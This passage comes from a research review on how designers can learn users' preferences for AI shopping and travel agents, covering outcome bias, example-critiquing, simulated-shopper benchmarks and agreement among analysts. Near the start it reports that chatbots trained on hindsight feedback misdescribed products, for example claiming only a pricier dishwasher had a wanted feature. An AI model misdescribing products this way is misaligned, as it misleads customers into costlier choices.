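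The human study tested the finished chatbots, but a language model supplied the feedback used to train them. To check the model's feedback against human judgment, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and comparing the model with the majority hides disagreement among individuals. The chatbots also gave shopping advice, so customers still made the final choice.

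Users who give feedback after the outcome may still not know whether another option would have been better. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the options at $950 and $770 both had them. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and would have found that it had the right racks, but would not have learned that the other model would have saved them $180.

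### Bad luck and bad decisions

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because "outcome" means different things in them. In the shop, buyers learned the television's actual resolution, which the chatbot had misdescribed despite having the correct figure in its product data. The traveller learned something that wasn't available to either them or the agent when the agent bought the ticket.

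Baron and Hershey consider it reasonable to use an outcome as evidence of what a decision-maker knew, or to revise a probability for similar future decisions. In their experiments, participants already had all the information the physician had, so the patient's death revealed nothing new about the decision. A designer can sort what users learn later by asking whether the agent could have known it at the time.

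| What the user learns later | What the agent could have known | What the agent or designer should change |
|---|---|---|
| The television doesn't have the required resolution | The resolution, from the product data | How the agent checks and describes products |
| A 20-hour layover was miserable | The length of the layover, but perhaps not how much the user would mind | The specification, by adding a limit on layovers |
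| The meeting was cancelled | A 10% risk of cancellation | The estimated risk, slightly |

Knowing the outcome therefore helps people judge whether they got what they wanted. The traveller with the layover may not have known how bad 20 hours in an airport would be until they spent them there. But it also makes people worse at judging whether a gamble was sensible, and a specification needs both judgements.

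### Asking before and after

Telling people to disregard the outcome did little in Fischhoff's experiment, so designers need something more concrete, such as asking people to consider how things could have gone otherwise. Fischhoff suggests that people who know what happened fit it into a coherent story and then struggle to imagine a different ending. A designer could ask the traveller to describe how the trip would have gone if the meeting had gone ahead, and then to judge the ticket again.

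Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing a bad result from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they judged. Both methods are fairly easy to apply to an agent if its record stores the options, prices and risks as they stood when it chose.

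Getting the critique of the decision before the outcome exists is simpler still. With flights, there are often weeks between purchase and departure. The designer could show the traveller both fares and the cancellation risk and ask, "Would you pay $200 more to avoid a 10% chance of losing $900?" Given the chatbot study, these facts should come from the airline's fare page and records of past cancellations, because the agent's own summary might make the purchase look better than it was.

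Some outcomes are known too soon for that. The designer can then show the record only up to the decision, or give it to someone who doesn't know the outcome. That person can judge whether the reasoning was sound, but not how much this traveller minds losing $900.

After the trip, the designer should ask a different question, such as "Did you get what you wanted, and what would you change about the trip?", so that the traveller can bring up the layover. The designer can then repeat the question about the fare. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes outcome-bias experiments in which people rate a decision, learn the result and rate it again. Because the odds stay the same in those experiments, researchers can attribute any change in the rating to the outcome. But a traveller's odds may have changed, so if the second answer differs, the designer should ask what the traveller has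 learned that would apply to the next booking. The designer has reason to change the specification if the traveller says "My client cancels all the time," but much less reason if the answer is only "I lost $900."

A person's first answer can influence their second, as it did for the students who repeated their earlier ratings. A researcher who wants to measure outcome bias should therefore ask separate groups. The influence is less of a problem for a designer, who wants the traveller to keep a considered view of the risk after one bad trip.

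Designers should also ask every traveller, or a random sample, the fare question instead of waiting for complaints. If 150 of the 1,000 travellers say in advance that they would pay for a refundable ticket, the agent can buy refundable tickets for those 150 and keep saving the others $200 a trip.

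## Whether reacting to examples reveals more than describing wants

A designer who knows that refunds matter can ask every traveller about refundable fares, but many other wishes would never make it onto a list of questions. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, observe that people "are not aware of all preferences until they see them violated". Their example is a traveller who doesn't think to mention the connecting airport until a proposed route involves changing planes somewhere they dislike.

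The main argument for critique is that people reveal more by reacting to examples than by describing what they want. A traveller describing a good trip in advance has to think of everything that could matter, while one criticising an itinerary only has to notice what bothers them about it. On this view, a traveller who objects to an airport in the itinerary disliked it all along, and seeing the itinerary reminded them.

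But the itinerary may also have helped to create the dislike. Someone who has never thought about connecting airports might see the route, form an impression on the spot, and say "not through there". A traveller with a long-standing dislike could make the same comment, so the agent can't tell from the comment alone whether to rely on it when booking next year's trips. If the traveller was only reacting to one screen, they may not feel the same way next week.

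### Preferences that people construct

Psychologists call preferences *constructed* when people work them out while answering a question or making a choice, instead of recalling an answer they already had. Some of the earliest evidence came from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's studies of paired gambles in the early 1970s. Many people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one but set a higher selling price on the unlikely large one, so they can't have based both answers on the same ranking. A common explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and more on the size of the prize when they name a price.

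Fischhoff extended the idea to surveys about people's values in 1991, and Bettman, Luce and Payne applied it to consumers in 1998. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) draw on both papers to argue that an AI agent shouldn't treat a user's preferences as already complete, because what the user sees and learns during the conversation will shape them.

The theory fits best when people don't know the options well. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes this as the usual situation of someone searching for a product. The theory still allows for people who know what they want, such as a consultant who flies the same route every Monday and has probably settled on a favourite flight. In the poster experiment, knowing more about art also seemed to steady students' ratings.

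A constructed preference, one formed while reacting to examples, can still be real. Someone who tries a sleeper train for the first time may want one on every later trip. For an agent, whether a preference is new matters less than whether it will last and whether the person would have formed a different one after seeing other examples.

### How example-critiquing works

Researchers built tools around critique long before conversational chatbots existed. In an *example-critiquing* recommender system, a person states one or two wishes and the system shows a few matching options. The person criticises one ("like this but cheaper") and the system searches again. This repeats until the person picks something.

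Some of these systems keep track of only the current example, and Viappiani and colleagues show how that can go wrong. Suppose a student wants a cheap, unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but at first mentions only the price. The system shows a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs. The student asks for something unfurnished and gets a 600-franc apartment 14 minutes away, then asks for something closer and gets an 800-franc apartment seven minutes away. When the student asks for something cheaper, the system returns to the 600-franc apartment because it didn't keep the request about distance. The student keeps cycling between these two apartments and never sees the best option, an unfurnished 600-franc studio five minutes away.

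Other systems add every criticism to a list of preferences. After the user says "unfurnished" and "within ten minutes", such a system finds the studio. It can also use the list as a specification for later searches, which makes it more like a delegated agent.

Each criticism adds a penalty to options that violate it. For example, a student who wants at least 30 square meters might accept slightly less, so the penalty is 0 at 30 square meters and rises steadily to a maximum of 1 at 25. A 28-square-meter flat gets a penalty of 0.4. The system can add up the penalties and show the flats with the lowest totals. It shows several because nobody's tolerance follows the standard curve exactly, and the student can correct for the error by choosing among them.

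Viappiani and colleagues argue that forms, the usual alternative to reacting to examples, can lead people to state preferences they don't have. If a form first asks a student to choose between a room, a studio and an apartment, a student who only cares about bringing their own furniture may choose "apartment", because apartments are usually unfurnished. The system then ranks apartments above a studio that would have suited them better. Decision researchers call such a stand-in a *means objective*. Similarly, a traveller who wants to arrive on time might request a particular airline because the form asks about airlines but not punctuality.

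### Checking a choice against the whole catalogue

Viappiani and colleagues used the *switching test*, a procedure from marketing research, to find out whether a tool leads people to the right option. A person chooses a flat with the tool, then goes through the whole catalogue in detail and says which flat they like best. The tool has succeeded if they keep their original choice, and *decision accuracy* is the share of people who do.

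In *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools*, Viappiani et al. compared form-filling with two versions of an example-critiquing tool and found that critiquing achieved almost three times the decision accuracy for slightly more effort. Part of the reason may be that forms lead people to state means objectives, which are preferences for things they believe will get them what they want. Viappiani (2007), in *Preference-based search with suggestions*, reports user studies in which forms led people to state incorrect preferences and make poor decisions as a result. Forms are a weak baseline, though, so these findings don't show that critique would do better than a long interview or a record of past choices.

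Researchers later studied which examples a tool should show. Viappiani and colleagues tested two versions of FlatFinder, a website where students could search real housing offers. One version showed the six flats that best matched the student's stated preferences. The other showed the three best matches and three suggestions, chosen to prompt preferences the student hadn't mentioned yet. Among 63 people who used the public site in winter 2004–2005, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences during the search, compared with 0.64 for the others (p = 0.002).

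In a supervised study, 40 students searched for a flat with and without suggestions, then reviewed all 100 flats to identify their favourite. Of those who started without suggestions, 45% had found their favourite after the first search and 80% after a second search with suggestions (p = 0.00076). Practice might explain some of that improvement, so other students searched in the opposite order. Of these, 72% found their favourite with suggestions and then 67% without, a drop of about one person. Practice alone didn't seem to help them, although they had less room to improve.

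Comparing only the first searches, 45% and 72%, avoids practice effects. But by a rough calculation, the p-value for that difference is about 0.09, so the benefit of suggestions is less certain than the jump from 45% to 80% implies.

These results somewhat support the idea that examples reveal existing wants. If the suggestions had only produced passing enthusiasm for whatever was on screen, more students should have changed their minds after seeing the rest of the catalogue. But they reviewed the catalogue right after using the tool, so any preferences formed along the way were still fresh. Some may also have stuck with their choice to be consistent, and none had tested it by living in the flat.

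Other findings fit both readings. According to Viappiani's thesis, 79% of the preferences people stated came from positive critiques, in which they noticed an opportunity they hadn't considered. So people were mostly seeing something attractive and deciding that they wanted it, rather than recognising an old dislike as Pu and Chen's traveller does.

Students also chose more expensive flats when they had suggestions, averaging 570 francs compared with 532 without them. Viappiani and colleagues take the higher rent as a sign of satisfaction, since people should pay more only for a flat that suits them better. A sceptic could call this upselling. Students who started without suggestions chose flats that cost 26 francs more once they had them. Viappiani and colleagues themselves think these students had become used to a high price and were then willing to go higher as they discovered more interesting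 features.

### What the examples leave out

People can only react to differences they can see, so critique depends heavily on which examples they get. Pu, Viappiani and Faltings illustrate this with a flight search in *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*. A traveller wants a low fare, an arrival by noon and a departure from the city airport near home, because the international airport is several hours away. At first, the traveller mentions only the fare.

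The table lists six of the example's eight flights, leaving out two expensive ones. To compare the six, suppose the fares are in dollars and the traveller would pay $180 to arrive by noon and $160 to avoid the distant airport. The last column adds $180 to the fare if the flight arrives after noon and $160 if it uses the distant airport.

| Fare | Arrival | Airport | Fare plus inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
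| $200 | 1 p.m. | Distant | $540 |
| $250 | 2 p.m. | Distant | $590 |
| $280 | 3 p.m. | Distant | $620 |
| $300 | 9 a.m. | Distant | $460 |
| $400 | Noon | Near | $400 |
| $400 | 4:30 p.m. | Near | $580 |

The system shows the two cheapest flights, and the traveller says that both arrive too late. The system adds a preference for earlier arrival and now shows the $300 flight along with the $200 one. Every flight shown so far leaves from the distant airport, so the traveller may assume that all affordable flights do and not complain. They book the $300 flight, although the $400 flight that lands at noon would have left them $60 better off. The resulting specification includes a price and an arrival time but nothing about airports.

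Viappiani and colleagues call this an *anchoring* effect, because people judge each option against the others they are shown instead of against everything available. Someone shown only three-kilogram laptops may never ask for a lighter one.

Suggestions are meant to solve this problem. The system looks for options that aren't the best match yet but could become so if the person stated one more preference. For each option, it estimates:

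chance of becoming a top option = 1 − (1 − p₁d₁) × (1 − p₂d₂) × …

Each bracket covers one attribute the person hasn't mentioned. In it, p is the chance that they have an unstated preference about that attribute, and d is the chance that such a preference would favour this option over all those currently ahead of it. In the housing example, Viappiani and colleagues set p at 0.5 for every attribute. For the 600-franc studio, d is 0.5 for the type of housing, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture, which gives 1 − (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75), or about 0.49. A furnished 500-franc room 32 minutes away scores only 0.13, because few people would have a reason to prefer it to the cheaper and closer room. The system therefore suggests the studio, and the student learns that they can live near the university for 600 francs.

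Variety alone doesn't achieve this. In the flight search, a method that picks the most different option might suggest a $900 flight that leaves from the near airport and arrives at 6 p.m. The traveller would dismiss it as too expensive and too late, and might then rule out the near airport. Pu and colleagues' method suggests the two $400 flights instead.

Showing more than one option at a time also helps. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* reports three user trials in which people made more accurate decisions when they could choose which of several items to critique than when they were shown only one, especially in the first round. An agent that presents a single finished itinerary and asks "what's wrong with it?" is therefore using a weaker form of critique.

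Anchoring is a bigger problem for a delegated agent than for a shopping website, because the agent will later choose from options the user never saw. Suppose every itinerary the traveller critiques includes a checked bag. They have no complaint about luggage, so they don't mention it. A month later the agent buys a fare that is $40 cheaper but doesn't include a bag. The traveller had approved of the bag in every example, but the agent can't tell that a feature matters if it never varies and the user never mentions it.

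### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's answers. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also helped them define their criteria, and some criteria seemed to depend on the particular answers they had seen. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*.

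If the same thing happens when people review an agent's work, a designer can't simply pool all the reviews. A traveller might approve five itineraries, some with tight connections, then notice a tight connection in the sixth and reject it and three more for that reason. The traveller's standard changed partway through, but a model that learns from all nine verdicts will predict that the traveller minds tight connections only some of the time.

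Some changes of verdict are just noise, though, as the three-day retest of chatbot responses suggested. To tell noise from drift, a designer can ask the traveller to review the first five itineraries again at the end. Noise should change verdicts in both directions and for no common reason, whereas drift should lead the traveller to reject itineraries with tight connections that they had approved earlier.

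Newer tests for agents include preferences that appear partway through a conversation. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, calls these *triggered* preferences. In one example, a traveller realises they need checked luggage only when the agent mentions a fare that includes it. Direct questions can't uncover these preferences, so the agent has to bring up the relevant information. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Triggered preferences were among the hardest to satisfy, along with requests that turned out to be impossible. Instructing the models to reason about their uncertainty didn't help. However, the users were language models following a script that told them when to reveal each preference.

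### Questions, examples and explanations

An example doesn't help everyone with everything. Someone buying hiking boots may have no idea what lug depth is (the depth of the tread on the sole), and a photograph of two boots won't tell them which terrain each one suits. Saracay and colleagues therefore divide features into three kinds, with names they take from economics:

- *Search* features are ones people can state as soon as someone asks, such as price or size.
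- *Experience* features are ones people can judge only after seeing examples.
- *Credence* features require technical knowledge, so people need an explanation first.

People can differ in how much they need to know about a feature before they can say whether they want it. A frequent flyer can say at once whether they want a "basic economy" fare, while someone who flies every few years first needs to know what the fare excludes.

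Saracay and colleagues tested this idea with 25 mostly young people recruited by word of mouth. Participants imagined that an AI agent was helping them shop for a sweater and answered a question about each of ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then answered again.

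Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Of the participants, 56% asked only for examples or only for explanations, and the rest asked for both at some point. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

The study is good evidence that a questionnaire would have missed some things or forced people to guess. The 85% and 75% figures are weaker evidence about preferences, because Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a success. They didn't check whether people gave the same answer a week later or chose a sweater that matched it. The study also had no group that was asked the question twice without getting help, so some people may have answered the second time because they felt they should. The figures also don't show whether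 people discovered a preference or created one. A person who sees four necklines and writes "V-neck" may have remembered what they usually wear or picked the nicest picture.

### Conversations with simulated shoppers

To test agents, Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark in which language models simulate shoppers. It uses catalogues of clothes, films and books, with 100 shoppers for each. Each shopper is based on a real customer's history, and its target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. At the start, the shopper can state only a few preferences. The agent has up to five turns to talk with the shopper, and can ask at most 20 questions and show at most ten items. The agent then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target.

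Under the benchmark's rules, the shopper becomes aware of a preference only when the agent takes the right action for that type of feature. A question is enough for a search feature, an experience feature requires an example that mentions it, and a credence feature requires an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had a complete list of preferences at the start. When it had to learn the preferences through conversation, the shopper ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. Under the full rules, no model succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three catalogues.

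The models relied on questions and examples, and none explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said clearly. Models often described an example by repeating the features the shopper had asked for, so the shopper learned nothing new. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with full catalogue entries, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

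That improvement suggests that designers could try describing examples more fully to real people. But the scores depend on how the researchers built the shoppers. They used past purchases to infer which features each shopper could state, with some odd results. For instance, all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about a book's author. The software that interpreted the agents' messages also identified the features in a question correctly only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have had no effect.

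Each shopper also has a fixed target from the start, which determines what the shopper will want once the agent unlocks a feature, so the preferences aren't really constructed. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent draws out hidden preferences, and its design rules out the possibility that the agent's examples change them.

A simulated shopper also can't be satisfied or disappointed, so these figures don't show how happy people would be with an agent's purchases. Real people might ask about a confusing feature without waiting for an explanation, or lose patience with a full catalogue entry. The five models are older than the strongest available in late 2026, so their scores may understate what current agents can do.

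### Telling a discovery from a suggestion

Designers could test whether examples reveal preferences or create them by varying the examples at random. Suppose they want to know how much extra travellers would pay to leave from a nearby airport instead of a distant one. They could show one group a flight from the nearby airport that costs $50 more, show another group one that costs $200 more, and then ask both groups the most extra they would pay.

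If travellers already had an amount in mind, the two groups' averages should be about the same. If the averages are $70 and $170, the answers came largely from the examples. The designers could ask again a few weeks later, without examples, to see whether the gap has closed. They could also offer both groups the same real flights and compare what each group books.

The critiques would still be useful even if the gap were large. Travellers in both groups may want the nearer airport and disagree only about how much it is worth. The specification should then record that the airport matters but leave out the dollar figure, and the agent should show the traveller both flights until their bookings reveal how much more they will pay for the nearer airport.

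## Whether different analysts draw the same requirements from the same comments

Whoever turns a transcript into requirements has to judge what to keep from each remark, for example recording that an airport matters but leaving out the dollar figure. This may be the designer who ran the session, a hired analyst or a language model. If two of them write different rules from the same remarks, the agent's bookings will depend partly on which one read the transcript.

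### One remark, three rules

Suppose an agent books a flight for a traveller who is visiting their sister. The traveller looks at the booking and says, "It's fine, though I'd have liked to get in before dinner."

An analyst first has to decide whether the comment expresses a want. "It's fine" sounds like approval, so a cautious analyst might write nothing down. An analyst who does record a want then has to decide how general it is, since the traveller may care about dinner on every trip or only when their sister is cooking. Finally, the analyst has to decide how much it matters. A late arrival could be a reason to reject a flight, or only a way to choose between two similar fares.

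Three analysts might each write a different, defensible rule. For the traveller's next trip, to a conference, the agent finds flights at $310 (arriving at 9 p.m.), $330 (7 p.m.) and $520 (5 p.m.).

| Rule in the specification | Flight the agent books |
|---|---|
| Always arrive before 6 p.m. | $520 |
| Pay up to $30 more to arrive earlier | $330 |
| Arrive before dinner on family visits, otherwise book the cheapest flight | $310 |

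Nothing in the remark settles which rule is right, yet the choice of analyst can cost the traveller $210.

### Measuring the overlap

Usability researchers have studied this kind of disagreement since the 1990s. They use the term *evaluator effect* for the finding that people who evaluate the same system report different problems. Their experiments compare lists of interface faults, so the results apply to requirements only by analogy. Analysts may well agree less about what users want, because they have to infer it rather than observe it on the screen as they would a fault.

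The usual measure is *any-two agreement*. For each pair of analysts, it is:

any-two agreement = items on both lists ÷ items on at least one of the two lists

The figure for a whole study is the average over all pairs of analysts. Suppose analysts A, B and C read the same interview. A lists five things the user wants, B lists four and C lists six.

| Pair | Wants on both lists | Wants on at least one list | Agreement |
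|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| A and C | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |
| B and C | 2 | 8 | 25% |

The average is 37.5%. If two of the wants appear on all three lists, the analysts have found nine different wants in total. The average analyst has then found 56% of the nine, and all three analysts have found the same 22%. These percentages all describe the same three lists, so readers have to check which measure a study reports.

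The 56% is a detection rate, the kind of figure Hertzum pooled to compare concurrent and retrospective sessions. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, points out a flaw in using it to measure agreement. Nobody knows how many problems an interface has, so researchers divide each evaluator's count by the number of different problems all the evaluators found. A single evaluator always scores 100%, and two evaluators with no problems in common still average 50%.

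Any-two agreement falls when one analyst lists more problems than the other, so low agreement can mean that one was more thorough, even if the two don't contradict each other. *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, by Lewis and Sauro, gives the example of a study in which one evaluator listed 14 problems and another listed 26. They had eight in common, an agreement of 25%. Even if all 14 had been on the longer list, agreement would have reached only 54%.

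### Same recordings, different lists

*The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) drew attention to the effect. Four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped sessions and together found 93 problems. Only 20% of these appeared on all four evaluators' lists, and 46% appeared on just one. Agreement was better for severe problems, of which 41% appeared on all four lists and 22% on just one.

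*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies of think-aloud tests and two inspection methods that don't involve users. Average agreement between pairs of evaluators on the problems they found ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed. Hertzum and Jacobsen blame vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. The problem of vague criteria is similar to the analyst's difficulty with "It's fine".

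Analysts also disagree about how much a problem matters. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, asked 19 experienced professionals to analyse recordings of five users. Nine watched moderated sessions and ten watched unmoderated ones. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems that their group found. For 24% of the problems that several people reported in the moderated sessions, and 30% in the unmoderated ones, one person rated the problem critical and another rated it minor. If analysts disagreed that much about what users want, one might treat a remark as a strict limit while another treated it as a tie-breaker.

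### Molich's comparisons and their critics

In Rolf Molich's Comparative Usability Evaluations, several teams each evaluate the same product in their own way. In the first, published in 1998, four teams evaluated a desktop calendar program. By Sauro's count they reported 162 problems, and only one appeared in all four teams' reports. Any-two agreement, the average overlap between two teams' lists of problems, was about 4%. In the fourth evaluation, it was 17% among teams that ran usability tests and 10.5% among teams of expert reviewers.

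Critics objected that Molich had controlled too little. The teams could usually choose their own methods, tasks, users and sample sizes, so they were often analysing different events. According to Sauro, that was partly Molich's point, since a company that hires a usability team gets that team's choices as well as its analysis. But because the teams made different choices, the 4% is weak evidence of how differently people read the same comments.

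In Sauro's review of 33 results, the median agreement between evaluators was 27%, and it was higher when they had watched exactly the same participants. Sauro gives a median of 59% for those studies, with a range from 28% to 75%, but the ten results marked as belonging to this group in the published table have a median of about 50%. That fits Sauro's advice to expect "about half the same problems". The remaining results have a median of 17%, the same figure that MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* gives for studies with few controls. Much of the disagreement in Molich's comparisons therefore probably came from the teams' different tests, but evaluators still disagree considerably when they all watch the same recordings.

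Hornbæk and Frøkjær raised the more basic objection that someone has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same problem. They had 50 novices run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, alone and in teams, while ten experts independently matched the same problems. Agreement was about 40%, but the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær doubt that a correct matching exists.

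A single decision about whether two analysts' notes match can change the measured agreement a lot. Suppose that in the interview above, only A wrote "avoid tight connections" and only B wrote "at least an hour between flights". If the researcher counts these as one want, agreement between A and B rises from 50% to 80%, and the average for all three rises from 37.5% to 47.5%. Whether they are the same want depends on what the agent will do with them. An agent following the first rule might look for another flight if the connection was 70 minutes at a huge airport, while one following the second would let the booking through.

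### From comments to recommendations about agents

The study of Operator and Manus by Shome and colleagues is a good case because it covers every step from participants' comments to recommendations. The researchers looked at how companies marketed 102 products as AI agents and sorted the advertised uses into operating other software, creating documents, and research or advice. They then chose a task for each use: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Each of the 31 participants did two of the tasks in an hour-long video call. All of them were new to agents, though most used chatbots often.

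Participants generally completed the tasks with reasonable success, although 14 ran into at least one operational error. They also filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. On average, Operator scored higher for holiday planning (88.8 against 78.0 for Manus), and Manus scored higher for slides (90.6 against 69.8 for Operator). Their scores for budgeting did not differ significantly. Each average comes from only 9 to 13 ratings.

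Two of the researchers separately coded three of the interviews, labelling each difficulty. They then met weekly to discuss further interviews, merge overlapping labels and group them into themes. They arrived at five barriers: the agents presumed trust, communicated too much, didn't match people's expectations of how agents work, fitted only one style of collaboration, and failed to recognise their own limits.

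The two coders settled disagreements by discussion and calculated no agreement statistic, in line with published guidance for qualitative research. This choice is defensible because discussion can show why two people read a remark differently, which a percentage can't. But readers can't tell how often the coders agreed before they talked, or whether another pair would have found the same five barriers.

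One participant complained that the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool or the plaza. Shome and colleagues present this as a problem of trust. Their codebook also has labels for agents that make assumptions, agents that don't ask questions, and results that aren't personal enough, and the complaint fits all three. A designer who blamed the assumptions might have the agent confirm its guesses before booking. One who blamed the lack of questions might add a questionnaire at the start, and one who blamed the lack of personalisation might store a user profile.

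Shome and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Ask about people's preferences and remember them.
- Have agents recognise when they are stuck or unsure.
- Adapt progress reports to the person and the task.
- Let people review the plan, and pause, stop or undo the work.
- Accept instructions in forms other than text.
- Support precise edits to a result.

Shome and colleagues did not test whether any of their proposed changes affected satisfaction. The sessions ended with an interview, and the usability scores describe Operator and Manus without the changes. They also propose seven measures for evaluating future agents, such as how often people have to intervene and how long they take to recover from an error, but none of the seven is satisfaction with the finished work.

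Some of the recommendations stay close to what people said. For example, one participant explicitly asked for a pause button. Other recommendations could conflict, because questions at the start would suit the participant who wanted to be asked about beds but add to the reading for another who found the agent's output overwhelming. An experiment could give some people an agent that asks such questions and others one that doesn't, then compare how satisfied they are with the trips it books.

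### Language models as analysts

A language model can code a thousand transcripts by the same instructions, which no team of analysts could do cheaply. But its coding can vary too. Lewis and Sauro describe a study in which usability researchers and repeated runs of ChatGPT-4 classified users' comments. They measured agreement with *kappa*, which compares two coders' agreement with what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

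kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most answers are "no". Two of the researchers judged whether each of 52 comments was about a website's appearance, and agreed on 50 of them, or 96%. Both answered "no" for 47 of those 50. Given how rarely each said "yes", chance alone would have produced 85.7% agreement, so kappa was (0.962 − 0.857) ÷ (1 − 0.857), or 0.73.

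The study's average kappa was 0.70 between human coders, 0.68 between ChatGPT runs, and 0.63 between a person and a ChatGPT run. Codings varied about as much between ChatGPT runs as between people. ChatGPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may be more consistent. The models that Wurgaft and colleagues tested also agreed less with human coders than the humans did with each other, even though the transcripts were about arithmetic.

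Agreement between analysts is harder to measure when they write requirements than when they sort comments. Kappa requires a fixed set of items, including those that both coders leave out of a category. When analysts make their own lists, nobody can count the requirements that neither of them thought of, so studies of the evaluator effect use any-two agreement instead.

### Turning speech into notes

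Some tools do the analyst's job while the person is still talking. In *PointAloud*, Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) built one for architects. As an architect talks and moves the mouse over a floor plan, language models divide the speech into notes. Each note has a short summary and a label such as "design intent", "problem" or "to-do", and the software pins it to the spot where the architect was pointing. The software also shows prompts beside the cursor to encourage the architect to say more.

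Twelve architects and interior designers used both PointAloud and a simpler version that showed only a live transcript. With each, they spent ten minutes planning how to turn an apartment into a childcare centre, then five minutes summarising their decisions as if for a client. On six-point scales, they rated PointAloud 1.25 points higher for keeping track of the design process and 1.50 points higher for remembering and reflecting on earlier work (p = 0.007 for both). They didn't find it significantly more distracting, and they spoke at about the same rate with both versions. Gmeiner and colleagues told everyone to think aloud both times, so the study can't show whether people would talk more with PointAloud without being told to.

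These results show that people found the notes useful, but Gmeiner and colleagues did not measure whether the notes were accurate. They didn't ask participants to check each summary against what they had meant, and they didn't compare the notes with a human analyst's. Participants may not have caught many errors, because they opened few notes while they worked. The software produced an average of 50 notes per person in about 15 minutes of thinking aloud, and people opened an average of 2.3. Seven of the twelve opened none. Most used the notes more when summarising than while working, but nobody made real use of the plain transcript. One participant worried that if they forgot to move the mouse, the software would attach a remark to the wrong room.

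The software's prompts can also suggest requirements to participants. While one participant was working, the software displayed the advice "Avoid storing strollers in pathways". The participant said that strollers should go in the corner, away from the main path, and the software turned this into a note about the design's intent. The participant may have agreed wholeheartedly, but the idea came from the software, and an agent that later read only the note would take it for the participant's own requirement. A tool like this should therefore store the prompt along with the reply.

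No agent acted on the notes in this study. The buttons for follow-up actions did nothing, because Gmeiner and colleagues included them only to see how people would react. No one has yet tested whether a specification made from such notes would produce a plan the architect likes.

### Agreeing on the wrong rule

Disagreement between analysts limits how accurate their specifications can be on average. Suppose two analysts' rules lead an agent to book different flights on 40% of trips, and the traveller has one favourite flight for each trip. At most one of the two bookings can be the favourite on those trips, so even if both sets of rules pick the favourite on every other trip, their average accuracy can be at most 80% (60% plus half of 40%).

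Even perfect agreement between analysts doesn't guarantee a good specification. Ten analysts who read that a traveller rejected a 6:05 a.m. flight as "too expensive" would probably all write down a price limit, even if the traveller's real objection was to the early departure. Analysts can agree because they share general theories about what people want, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who had never seen an application, agreed with people who had read it. Repeated runs of one language model have even more in common, so they can agree for the same reason.

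Researchers can also raise agreement in ways that make the specification worse. If they tell analysts to count only sentences that begin "I want", everyone will leave out the remark about dinner. Analysts might also agree on the rule "prefers convenient arrival times", which is too vague for the agent to choose among the three conference flights.

Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators to counter the evaluator effect. This works well for finding faults, but combining several analysts' rules in a specification is riskier. If one analyst writes "always arrive before 6 p.m.", the agent will follow that rule on every trip, no matter how many of the others thought the traveller was only making conversation.

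A designer could instead give each analyst's rules to a copy of the agent and have every copy choose from the same 50 sets of flights. Comparing the bookings avoids arguments about whether two differently worded rules mean the same thing. When the copies choose different flights, the designer can ask the traveller which one they would take. The designer should also ask about some trips where every copy chose the same flight, since the analysts may all have misread the traveller in the same way.

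## The gap between what people say they want and what they choose

When copies of an agent pick different flights, the designer can ask the traveller which one they would take. But nobody is actually buying the flight, and the traveller might choose differently when spending their own money. A *stated preference* is what people say they want, and an *enacted preference*, which economists call "revealed preference", is what their choices show. When the two disagree, an agent has to follow one of them.

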